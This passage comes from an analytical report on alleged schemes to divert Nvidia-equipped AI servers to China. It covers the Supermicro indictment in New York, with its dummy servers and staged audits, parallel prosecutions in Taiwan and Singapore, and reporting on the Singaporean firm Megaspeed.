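Prosecutors call Chang a general manager in the Taiwan office, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls Chang a sales manager. Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

The customer was a company in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls Company-1. It bought $99.7 million of goods from Supermicro in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended in June, making it the 11th-largest customer, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. Prosecutors put Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion, so nearly all of them must have come after the middle of 2024. Such fast growth should attract the compliance team's attention, and prosecutors say it did. Company-1 would also have been very valuable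 to the people responsible for selling to it, and Liaw was the senior vice president for business development.

### The route through Taiwan

In this case, two of the supplier's own people allegedly told the customer what to order, whereas in the Tampa and Houston cases outsiders allegedly lied to a supplier. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the route as follows.

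1. Brokers found customers in China. Liaw and Chang then directed executives at Company-1 to order servers from Supermicro, supposedly for Company-1's own use.
2. Supermicro assembled the servers, often in the United States, and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
3. Supermicro delivered them from Taiwan to Company-1, elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A shipping and logistics company working for Company-1 took the servers out of Supermicro's packaging and put them in unmarked boxes.
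5. The boxes went to China, without a US licence.

The papers for the flight out of the United States presumably described a routine shipment, with a manufacturer moving its own products to its own site. The deception concerned what would happen to the servers after they reached Taiwan. Supermicro's sales records would have accurately shown that a regular customer had bought and received servers, so an auditor who examined only those records would have learned nothing about China.

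The unmarked boxes hid the servers on the last leg only from people who did not open them. Prosecutors don't allege that anyone disguised the servers inside, as workers in Houston allegedly did with the SANDKYAN labels. The repacking may also have provided boxes for the dummy servers. It would have left Company-1 with a large supply of empty Supermicro boxes, and prosecutors say the dummy servers later turned up in Supermicro boxes. It is unclear from the published accounts whether these were the same boxes.

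The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about seven times Company-1's average rate of buying, if its $2.5 billion of purchases were spread over the full two years. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the version of the announcement on the U.S. Department of Justice's national website, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" going to China, which looks too low for $510 million worth. The same official's statement in the Manhattan version has "significant quantities" instead.

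#### The rush before 13 May

That batch was probably timed to beat a rule the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world from mid-May. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote that Supermicro could ship "all your 512 x B200 by Feb", and again mentioned the deadline. If he meant 512 accelerators, the order was for 64 servers. The Trump administration dropped the rule days before companies had to comply with it.

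These messages are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't mention China and any salesperson with foreign customers had a reason to hurry. A sale that was lawful in April might have needed a licence in June. The messages do show that Liaw knew the rules well and was personally involved in Company-1's orders, which matters if the defence is that he was too senior to know about the account.

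In March 2025 the same executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured the executive, then kept asking about orders. In August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, probably those of the two ALX defendants announced that month. Liaw replied with sobbing emojis and allegedly kept working with Chang and Sun.

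When a customer that has suddenly become enormous says "I'm very concerned" about a crackdown, the seller should ask why, even though an honest customer could also worry that its deliveries might be delayed. Prosecutors will presumably argue that Liaw already knew the reason and so didn't ask.

### How the orders got past the compliance team

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team began to audit the customer and put holds on its orders. A hold keeps goods from shipping until someone answers the team's questions. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment, Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds removed.

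It gives no details of those steps. A co-founder with a board seat may not have needed an especially good argument, and a compliance officer may have found it hard to keep refusing a co-founder. The defendants and Company-1's executives also allegedly supplied false documents and messages that named Company-1 as the end user. In the Atlanta case, the seller noticed that nobody from the Thai customer was on the email thread. Company-1 avoided that problem because it was a real company whose executives would answer when Supermicro asked.

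#### The leases

Chang allegedly also helped produce false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance team had good reason to ask about this. If the 2,107 servers in the August 2025 audit had each held eight H100s, running them would have taken about 21 megawatts before cooling. Few companies have that much spare capacity, and those that do can show it during a site visit.

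A lease is much easier to provide as proof. It records that a landlord has agreed to provide space, and someone willing to forge an end-user statement can also forge a lease. To check it, the compliance team would have needed to contact the data centre directly, using contact details that came from neither Company-1 nor Chang. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone did.

#### The "friendly" auditor

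Supermicro's compliance team started auditing Company-1 in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to do the inspection, and worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits.

The word "friendly" appears in quotation marks in accounts of the indictment, so it may come from a message between the defendants. It could mean that the auditor, whom nobody has publicly charged, was in on the scheme, or only that Chang expected this person to be undemanding. Either way, the audit was worthless, because it was supposed to give the company evidence that didn't depend on the sales staff, and one of the sales managers was allegedly choosing who would collect it.

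At the time, Supermicro's accounting firm, Ernst & Young, had resigned (in October 2024), and Nasdaq was threatening to remove the company's shares from the exchange. These problems may have made it easier for a weak audit of one customer to pass without comment, though prosecutors are not reported to have made this argument.

### The August 2025 count

The second audit, in August 2025, was supposed to be more rigorous, so this time the warehouses couldn't be empty. Sun and Chang allegedly filled them with dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines in Supermicro's boxes.

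Sun allegedly said the job would need about 100 people, as well as forklift operators and meals. The plans included a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse so that workers could take short breaks. Prosecutors say there were thousands of dummies. Gerut first reported hundreds, then thousands in a later article, and the audit result fits the higher figure better. Sun texted Liaw afterwards that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!", and was allegedly placing new orders within days.

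It is unclear from the published accounts which purchases the auditors were trying to find. At the $266,330 a server quoted in the Atlanta purchase order, 2,107 servers would be worth about $561 million. That is less than a quarter of the value of everything Company-1 bought but close to the value of the spring batch, so the audit may have covered those machines. It could also have covered a sample of purchases from several months. Servers with B200s cost more, so the true value of the 2,107 servers was probably higher.

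#### Who did the counting?

According to Gerut's account of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. In EconoTimes's slightly different account, one auditor was away, lodging with a buyer in Southeast Asia, and Supermicro's compliance team recorded the count.

Both accounts could be true if there were several auditors and only one was absent, or if the absent auditor wrote down a number that someone else supplied. In the second case, a hundred people would have prepared three warehouses for an inspector who was not there. The dummies may hardly have been tested, since they would have needed to look convincing only in photographs. The Justice Department has published photographs of the dummies in a warehouse at the time of the audit but has not said who took them.

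Fortune (2026) quotes an outside commentator who called the result a "Potemkin warehouse" and the scheme "pretty sophisticated", and noted that the compliance function had apparently not detected it. The scale was certainly unusual, but an auditor who accepts hospitality from the company being audited and leaves the site during the count could be fooled by much cruder props. Until a trial shows what the auditors examined, it is hard to know how much the dummies contributed to the scheme's success.

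The servers' location was a warning sign that auditors could have seen without opening a box. Company-1 was supposed to be the end user, and the leases were supposed to show that it had data centres, yet the auditors were counting machines in warehouses. AI servers lose value quickly as new models come out, so a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them in the spring would want them running by August. A customer could have blamed construction delays, which do happen, but it would still have been reasonable to ask when the servers would be installed and then return to check.

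### The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025

In December 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent an officer to conduct a post-shipment verification of Company-1's purchases. The published accounts do not include the reason for the visit, which could have been a routine check on a large buyer or a response to a tip. Charges followed three months later, so investigators may already have known roughly what was happening.

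Sun and a second broker, whom prosecutors call Broker-1, allegedly prepared for it by reusing some of the August dummies. They took the dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and apply labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, and packed everything back into Supermicro boxes.

The new stickers were presumably meant to supply the serial numbers an officer would check. An officer on such a visit usually compares what is in the building with a list from the export records, so a box with the wrong number would fail even if the machine inside looked genuine. The August dummies may have carried numbers from a different set of purchases. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the new stickers came off genuine servers or somebody printed them.

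Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the work. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Prosecutors released stills showing two people, whom they identify as Sun and Broker-1, beside large cardboard boxes. Nobody has said publicly whose cameras they were. They might have belonged to Company-1, which rented the warehouse, or to the landlord, or investigators might have installed them. If they were ordinary security cameras, Sun and the broker apparently didn't think about being recorded.

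The footage is valuable because it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of a message. People who work with real servers sometimes have reason to relabel a box, but it is hard to think of one for moving serial-number stickers onto non-working replicas the day before a government inspection. The footage cannot connect Liaw to the scene, so prosecutors need messages or a witness for that.

During the visit, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", from the law firm that represented Company-1, and answered the officer's questions. EconoTimes says he claimed to be an assistant there. The role would have given him a reason to be present and speak for the company, but it also meant a federal officer could later identify him, and it made each false answer potential evidence. AsiaOne reports that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to the officer about servers that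 had already gone to China.

Prosecutors say only that the dummies were part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer was deceived, noticed something, or already knew. Liang, Supermicro's chief executive, went further in a letter that Supermicro (2026) published in March, writing that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". The letter may be right, but Supermicro has an obvious interest in saying this, because a company looks less careless if the government fell for the same trick.

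### What a count can prove

An inspector can count the boxes, open them to see that each contains an object of about the right size and shape, and check that the serial numbers on the stickers match the sales records. These checks are useful against a customer that has simply sent the goods away and hopes nobody will visit, but they don't show whether there is a working computer inside the metal case.

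An inspector who opened a server's case could see whether the accelerators were there. The published accounts describe the dummies as physical replicas but don't include details of what, if anything, was inside them.

Switching a server on is a much stronger test. The inspector can then read the server's electronically stored serial number, see which accelerators are installed, and compare the serial number and each accelerator's identifier with the manufacturer's records instead of relying on a sticker. A dummy server, as prosecutors defined it, does not work, so it would have failed this test immediately.

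The inspector wouldn't have to test all 2,107 machines. If every machine is a replica, testing one is enough. If only one in ten is a replica, an inspector who tests 29 machines has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times, or a little under 5%. These odds hold only if the inspector picks the machines at random. They don't hold if the customer or a sales manager chooses what to show, and Chang allegedly managed the auditors' access.

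Testing AI servers in a warehouse may be impractical, because the building may lack a suitable power supply and the customer might reasonably object to strangers unpacking a machine that costs as much as a house. An inspector could avoid most of these problems by testing a few machines in the data centre where they are supposed to be working. If a customer claims to have 2,107 servers but cannot show one running, it probably does not have them.

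Even a successful test proves only that a machine was there on that day. It doesn't show who is using the machine remotely, and the owner could still sell it the following week.

### Sun's guilty plea

According to Tom's Hardware, Sun pleaded not guilty in April 2026 at the same hearing as Liaw. Six months later, Sun changed the plea to guilty on four counts.

The March indictment had charged each defendant with only three of these. The fourth, which AsiaOne describes as a conspiracy to obstruct justice, was new. The reports don't say what it was based on. It may have been the performance for the Commerce officer or something Sun did after learning of the investigation.

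By pleading guilty to conspiracy, Sun has admitted agreeing with at least one other person to break the export rules. That person could be Chang, Broker-1 or somebody at Company-1 rather than Liaw. The published accounts do not quote what Sun told the judge, so it is unclear whether Sun admitted the details about the hair dryer, the false name or the number of dummies. The charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States most likely covers the deception of the Commerce Department, since such charges commonly involve obstructing an agency's work by dishonest means.

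Reports from the time support the October date for the plea. AsiaOne and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, both give 8 October. Constantin cites Bloomberg and says the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*, dated 9 October, refers to "newly unsealed court documents". The 12 November date in EconoTimes may therefore belong to a later version or filing, or be a mistake.

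The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, after both reported dates for Liaw's trial. Prosecutors often prefer this order because it lets the judge take a witness's help into account. Sun is under home detention in New York, and the authorities have frozen two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank.

Sun could be a very useful witness. Sun allegedly organised the August staging, reported the result to Liaw, and met the Commerce officer. If Liaw knew the 2,107 units were fake, Sun is one of the few people who could testify to it from direct knowledge.

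### Liaw's defence

Liaw pleaded not guilty in Manhattan on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. His lawyer, Guy Petrillo, told Fortune (2026) that Liaw "cares deeply about the company, and its employees" and "looks forward to clearing his good name".

The defence has not publicly answered the charges in detail, but the quoted messages suggest a possible argument. A guilty executive might write "That's spectacular!" after a successful fraud, but so might an innocent one on hearing that an important customer had passed its audit. The texts about the May deadline are ordinary sales talk if Company-1 was a genuine user. Liaw could therefore argue that Chang, Sun and Company-1 ran the scheme and deceived Liaw, among others.

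If the indictment is accurate, that argument has a serious problem. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted apps to discuss where in China the servers should go and how to keep the truth from the compliance team. Any such message that Liaw wrote or answered would be far more damaging than the ones in the press. However, the announcement attributes these conversations to the defendants as a group, and none of the published quotations from Liaw mentions a delivery to China.

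The motive is also less clear than in the other cases. Jay Clayton, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said the purpose was "to drive sales and generate revenues", but those revenues went first to Supermicro. The announcement does not mention any commission or bribe paid to Liaw, though a co-founder could benefit from higher sales in other ways. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, but a jury may wonder why a 71-year-old with a long career would take the risk.

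Judge Edgardo Ramos originally set the trial for 2 November 2026. In June, Liaw's lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and that its response could produce documents material to the defence. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that the trial then moved to March 2027. The May court date in EconoTimes may reflect a further delay.

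### Supermicro's account of the deception

Supermicro has said from the start that the alleged conduct broke its policies. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, and Liaw resigned from the board on 20 March. Liang's letter calls the company "a victim of the elaborate schemes". Prosecutors agree with the company on the central point, that the defendants deceived its compliance team.

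A company can be criminally liable under American law even if its own executives deceived it. Prosecutors can generally hold it responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, and Supermicro received the revenue from $2.5 billion of sales. Prosecutors have so far chosen not to charge Supermicro. The grand jury subpoena asked for documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has asked for records about customers, including Company-1. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't imply that the recipient is a suspect.

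On 20 August, Supermicro (2026) announced the results of an internal investigation led by two independent directors. The investigators found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" had known about the alleged scheme, but this finding does not cover Liaw and Chang, who had already left. They also did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". That is consistent with the indictment, which alleges that Supermicro sold directly to Company-1 and that the Chinese customers were hidden behind that company.

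The announcement also says that the compliance staff acted in good faith. This is hard to reconcile with a "friendly" auditor on Supermicro's payroll, unless the auditor was naive or came from another department. The company dismissed or disciplined several people in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules, but did not say what they had done. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

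An earlier review had also cleared the company. After Ernst & Young resigned in 2024, Susie Giordano, a board member, examined 11 export transactions, among other subjects. She saw no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to get around the export rules or knew that products might be diverted. Prosecutors say the scheme was running at the time. The review's public summary discusses Russia and does not mention China, so the 11 transactions may not have included any of Company-1's. Even if they did, the paperwork would have shown sales to an established customer in a country where they were allowed.

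In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, servers and other hardware went there through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003, and a senior sales director knew or had reason to know about the embargo. The company paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements and set up an export-control programme. The authorities did not charge any of the founders. The case is too old to be much evidence of what Liaw knew in 2025, but it means the company had already encountered a simpler version of this route, with a hidden customer behind a foreign distributor. Taiwanese prosecutors have since brought their own case against employees of Supermicro and Nvidia.

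## Charges filed in Taiwan and Singapore

The Taiwanese case involves far fewer servers than the New York one, but one of the accused worked for Nvidia. On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people over an order for 130 Supermicro servers containing B300s, and said 74 had reached China. In Singapore, the fraud case that began with three men in February 2025 has grown to five people and six companies. As of the latest reports, neither case had reached a verdict, so everything below is alleged.

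### The order for 130 servers

The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), which summarises the prosecutors' statement, customers for B300 servers must be on an Nvidia whitelist, must document who will use the machines and for what, and may not resell them. The two people who ran Flying Tiger, both surnamed Chen, allegedly set out in February 2025 to resell servers for profit after getting the company onto the whitelist. Prosecutors have not disclosed how they got it on the list.

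The servers were supposed to go into a data centre run by Chief Telecom, which rents out space for other companies' machines. For any order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both Nvidia and Supermicro have to inspect the site. A real inspection should have stopped the order, because Chief Telecom had neither the electricity nor the bandwidth for 130 servers. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed nearly 2 megawatts before cooling. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the site lacked the capacity and hid it. An Nvidia manager surnamed Chang then asked Nvidia to approve the order on the basis that the required checks were complete, and Supermicro agreed to sell.

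The Bureau of Industry and Security lists a lack of electrical power as a warning sign. The sellers' procedure rightly included a question about it, but an insider allegedly gave a false answer.

Some of the defendants also created fake websites, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). AP doesn't say which companies the websites were for. The Houston group had discussed making a fake website for its shell company.

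### How the servers left Taiwan

Flying Tiger allegedly had its approval and had taken delivery of two servers when its original buyer ran out of money. Lu, the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, referred it to a buyer in China. In the Houston and Tampa cases, by contrast, Chinese customers allegedly placed orders before the Americans looked for chips. In Taiwan, a place on the whitelist seems to have been hard to get, and buyers easy to find once Flying Tiger was on it.

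The second transaction was for 64 servers. A trader surnamed Wang, who ran the company Long Wins, heard about them from a Supermicro sales manager, also surnamed Wang, and gave Lu the details of another Chinese buyer. The two Chens then allegedly gave Supermicro's Taiwan branch a false statement to get the servers released.

These 66 servers went to Chinese buyers in three batches. Fifty travelled through Indonesia, and AP reports that 16 went directly to China. It is harder to explain how the direct shipments were hidden, since the shippers could not easily have listed a harmless destination on the papers for a flight to China. They may have misdescribed the goods instead, but the published accounts don't include the description they used. Prosecutors did charge the head of a customs clearance company.

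The third transaction, for another 64 servers, mostly failed. Eight went to Japan, where some of the defendants had set up a company, and from there to Hong Kong and mainland China. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. If every server held eight accelerators, a total of 592 B300s got through and 448 were seized.

The American licence rule of November 2026 would now cover the Indonesian leg, but not the Japanese one.

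The Chen in charge of Flying Tiger is still at large and has not been indicted. Prosecutors say this Chen received more than $21.2 million in illicit proceeds from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. An H100 server cost roughly that much in the Atlanta and Earthmade cases, and a B300 server costs considerably more, so the figure is probably profit rather than the full price, which would mean a very large mark-up.

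### What each defendant is accused of

Taiwanese prosecutors published only surnames. The Nvidia manager is not the Chang in the New York case, who worked for Supermicro.

| Defendant | Position | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager, Nvidia's Taiwan office | Asked Nvidia to approve the order and said the checks were complete |
| Wang | Sales manager, Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Told the trader about the servers; knew of the illegal sale and agreed to share the proceeds |
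| Lin | Sales manager, Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Learned from Wang about the illegal sale; separately accused over Albatron's money |
| Lu | Chief executive, Albatron | Referred Flying Tiger to a Chinese buyer; also accused over Albatron's money |
| Chen | President, Flying Tiger | Planned the resale with the other Chen and gave Supermicro a false statement |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Found the second Chinese buyer |
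| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | No individual act reported |
| Yu | Head of Chance See, a customs clearance company | No individual act reported |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Issued four false invoices to hide the flow of money |

The last row covers a related case. Ho, a friend of Lin's, allegedly sent Lu fake invoices, costing Albatron about NT$39 million (a little over US$1 million).

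#### The Nvidia manager

In the document quoted by AP, prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs". In Focus Taiwan's slightly different account, Chang asked Nvidia for approval. Both could be right if Nvidia gave approval more or less automatically once a manager had confirmed the inspection.

The chipmaker's review in the Atlanta case was useful because it came from a second company, independent of the distributor. In Taiwan, the second company's representative allegedly vouched for the customer. The procedure there included a whitelist, end-user documents, a site inspection and two approvals, but because of this alleged involvement, it may have depended on the honesty of very few people.

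The published accounts are less clear about what Chang knew. They don't report that Chang took any money, whereas prosecutors do describe an agreement to share proceeds at Supermicro. An employee can commit breach of trust for somebody else's benefit without taking a bribe, but a defence lawyer would certainly ask what Chang stood to gain. Chang might also say that someone else had reported the inspection as done. Prosecutors presumably have evidence against this, because they want the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. They also complain of Chang's "clearly poor attitude following the offense", which probably means Chang has not confessed.

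TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* instead reports that prosecutors want sentences of up to six years. The longer sentence may be for Lin, Lu or Ho, who face an additional charge under the Securities and Exchange Act.

Nvidia spokesperson Patrick Rutherford told AP that the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities to help resolve the allegations quickly. Supermicro said that its own cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. None of the accounts includes a response from the accused, several of whom were being held incommunicado.

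### The Singapore fraud case

The Singaporean investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They charged three of the nine the next day.

Two of the three, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of Aperia International. Police charged its chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. From November 2023 to February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of servers they were buying. The March 2025 charges described a different alleged false statement. techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*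 quotes charge sheets alleging that the men promised not to transfer the servers to anyone but the authorised recipients. Reselling the servers would make both statements false, but the newer allegation is simpler to prove because prosecutors need only show that Aperia was not the end user.

The third man, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a separate company called Luxuriate Your Life. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) says that in November 2023 Li falsely told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others, and that he was one of its employees. The leasing claim could explain why a company with that name was buying servers, since a firm that rents them out doesn't need to use them itself.

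Li is also charged with helping someone access another company's bank account without permission, and with helping a director of another company neglect their duties. Together, the charges suggest a company with a director in name only and someone else operating its account, though the police do not say so.

#### The value and the 917 servers

In March 2025, Singapore prosecutors told the court that the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. That is more than in any American case except the one in New York. The charges have since expanded to a third supplier, so the total may have risen.

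The laundering charges give some idea of how much the executives made. Wei allegedly put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house, bought between July and October 2024, and received another S$3.2 million in bank accounts. Woon and Lim allegedly received about S$1 million each. These sums total roughly US$33 million. The American filings contain much less information about profits.

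On 13 November 2026, police charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, with acquiring 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the charges are for money laundering. The servers are allegedly the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, and the companies allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe so. Prosecutors can therefore charge a later buyer without showing that the buyer lied to Dell or exported anything.

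The sales are also the best public evidence against Aperia. If the company had been the end user of its servers, it would have had no reason to sell 917 of them, in batches averaging 22.

*Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the purchases at more than US$100 million. At US$100 million, each server would have cost about $109,000, well under half the price in the Atlanta purchase order. Either the true total is much higher, or many of the servers had older or fewer accelerators. The police have not published the server models, and officials have said only that the servers probably contained items under US export control.

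#### The onward route and the defence

According to the preliminary investigation, servers from Dell and Supermicro went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Their final destination is unclear. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators were trying to find out whether it was Malaysia. The police statements of April and July 2026, which set out the charges against the four original defendants, do not mention China, Nvidia or chips.

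Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge. Their lawyers told Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, that the authorities should take "regulatory flux" into account, and that the deals had to comply with several countries' rules. The American rules did change repeatedly in this period. But the charge is that Aperia lied about who would use the servers, and changes to the licensing rules don't affect whether its statements were true. The argument would be stronger if the dispute were about the meaning of "end user". A cloud company that keeps its servers and rents out computing time could honestly call itself the end user, though that would be hard to argue for servers it had sold.

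Pre-trial conferences for Wei and the companies were due on 14 August 2026. Shi and the two newest corporate defendants are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The suppliers are the alleged victims, and The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused them or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

### How local law shapes the filings

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Prosecutors there instead look for ways the same events broke Singaporean law, such as a false statement to a supplier. That offence carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as a violation of the US Export Control Reform Act.

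In an American export case, prosecutors have to show that a particular item needed a licence, that nobody had one, and that the defendant knew it was unlawful to export the item without one. Their filings are therefore full of classification numbers, shipping papers and messages about China. They also describe lies to the seller, but mainly as evidence of what the defendant knew.

The offence charged in Singapore is lying to suppliers, so the charges cover who told what to which supplier and when, and where the money went afterwards. Prosecutors don't need to describe boxes, labels or customs declarations. Workers could have relabelled all 917 servers without this appearing in the charges, so the case is not evidence that the Singapore sellers used only paperwork while the Houston group went further.

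Taiwan's main charges are breach of trust and forgery, according to the Taipei Times (2026). TaiwanPlus also mentions "illegal exports", but neither the Taipei Times nor Focus Taiwan lists an export offence, and the phrase may only describe what happened. To prove breach of trust, prosecutors must show what duty an employee owed the employer and how the employee broke it. This is probably why the Keelung statement describes the whitelist and the eight-server inspection threshold, which the accounts of the American cases do not. The charge also makes Nvidia and Supermicro the injured parties. The statement may somewhat overstate how strict their controls were, because strict controls make the betrayal look worse.

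Countries can also differ on whether the same conduct counts as a completed crime. In the Atlanta case, American prosecutors charged English with conspiracy over orders that never shipped. If English had signed the false certifications in Singapore, a prosecutor there could have charged each one as a completed fraud.

Charging a buyer with lying has a practical advantage when the goods have disappeared abroad. If the buyer claimed to be the end user and then sold the servers to another company in Singapore, all the evidence is in Singapore or with the supplier, but if the suspected lie is about the final destination, investigators need records from Malaysia and beyond. The Ministry of Home Affairs described this problem in November 2026, when discussing its inquiry into another company, Megaspeed. It also complained that Supermicro had given only "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests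 to the US authorities for help with the company had produced little. Three months earlier, Supermicro had credited its own cooperation for the arrests in Taiwan.

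## Suspected schemes known only from reporting and official inquiries

Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, but no prosecutor had announced charges against it by early December 2026. Journalists, legislators and officials have described other methods that have not led to charges, including emptying a data centre after its inspection and selling banned chips openly in Shenzhen.

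Nobody has sworn to these accounts, as an agent swears to a complaint. Reporters can't subpoena a bank or seize a phone, but they can buy trade data, read procurement notices and visit offices. This evidence tends to show what somebody bought or wanted to buy, but to reveal little about where the goods ended up.

### Megaspeed

US officials suspect that Megaspeed bought AI chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and then sent some to China. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), the company began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business with state-backed investors, split off its Singapore operation. In early 2024, Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

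Malaysian import records list more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware, worth nearly $2 billion in total, to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. The average shipment was worth a little under $10 million, compared with $7.6 million for the 27 servers in the Earthmade case. Most of the shipments came from Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Since 2023, Inspur has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist whose members need a licence to buy American goods, but Aivres is not on it.

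One shipment to Malaysia in June 2024 contained $25.4 million of servers with H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for Chinese customers, and the United States restricted it in late 2023. The shipment could suggest that the servers were bound for China, but Aivres may just have had stock that it could no longer sell there.

The import records are good evidence that the servers reached Malaysia, but they don't show what happened to them afterward. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment was still in boxes, which concerned officials because some companies show inspectors the goods and later ship them elsewhere. But the large deliveries had started less than three months earlier, so slow installation could also explain the boxes.

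Bloomberg later compared Megaspeed's imports with the capacity of its known data centres and found a gap, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* recounts. The research group Epoch AI infers from Bloomberg's findings that the Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. The gap is harder to explain innocently than a pile of boxes, but the comparison is reliable only if it covers every site the company used, and Megaspeed also had hardware in Indonesia. A chip missing from a Malaysian data centre could be in a warehouse, in another company's building or in China.

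Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said in October 2025 that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed several times, found no evidence of diversion, and seen it "running a small commercial cloud". At the price per server in the Earthmade case, $2 billion would buy about 7,000 servers. The real number was probably lower because newer models cost more, but it would still be a lot of hardware for a small cloud.

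At that time, according to The New York Times, US officials did not have conclusive evidence that any of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China. The newspaper found nobody who said that Megaspeed's servers had a Chinese buyer, whereas an alleged conspirator in the Earthmade case told a Malaysian official that the servers in that case did.

#### Who owned the company

A case against Megaspeed might not require tracing any servers to China. If the company was really headquartered in China, BIS's position is that selling it the chips required a licence wherever it installed them.

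Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company based outside China owned all of Megaspeed and that it had no Chinese shareholders. According to corporate records, the owner is a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean based in Shanghai. At the shell company's address, reporters found an accounting firm where nobody knew how to reach Tan. At Megaspeed's office, where two people were working, a human resources manager said most of the directors lived in China and most of the clients were Chinese. Speedmatrix's registered address was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign on it.

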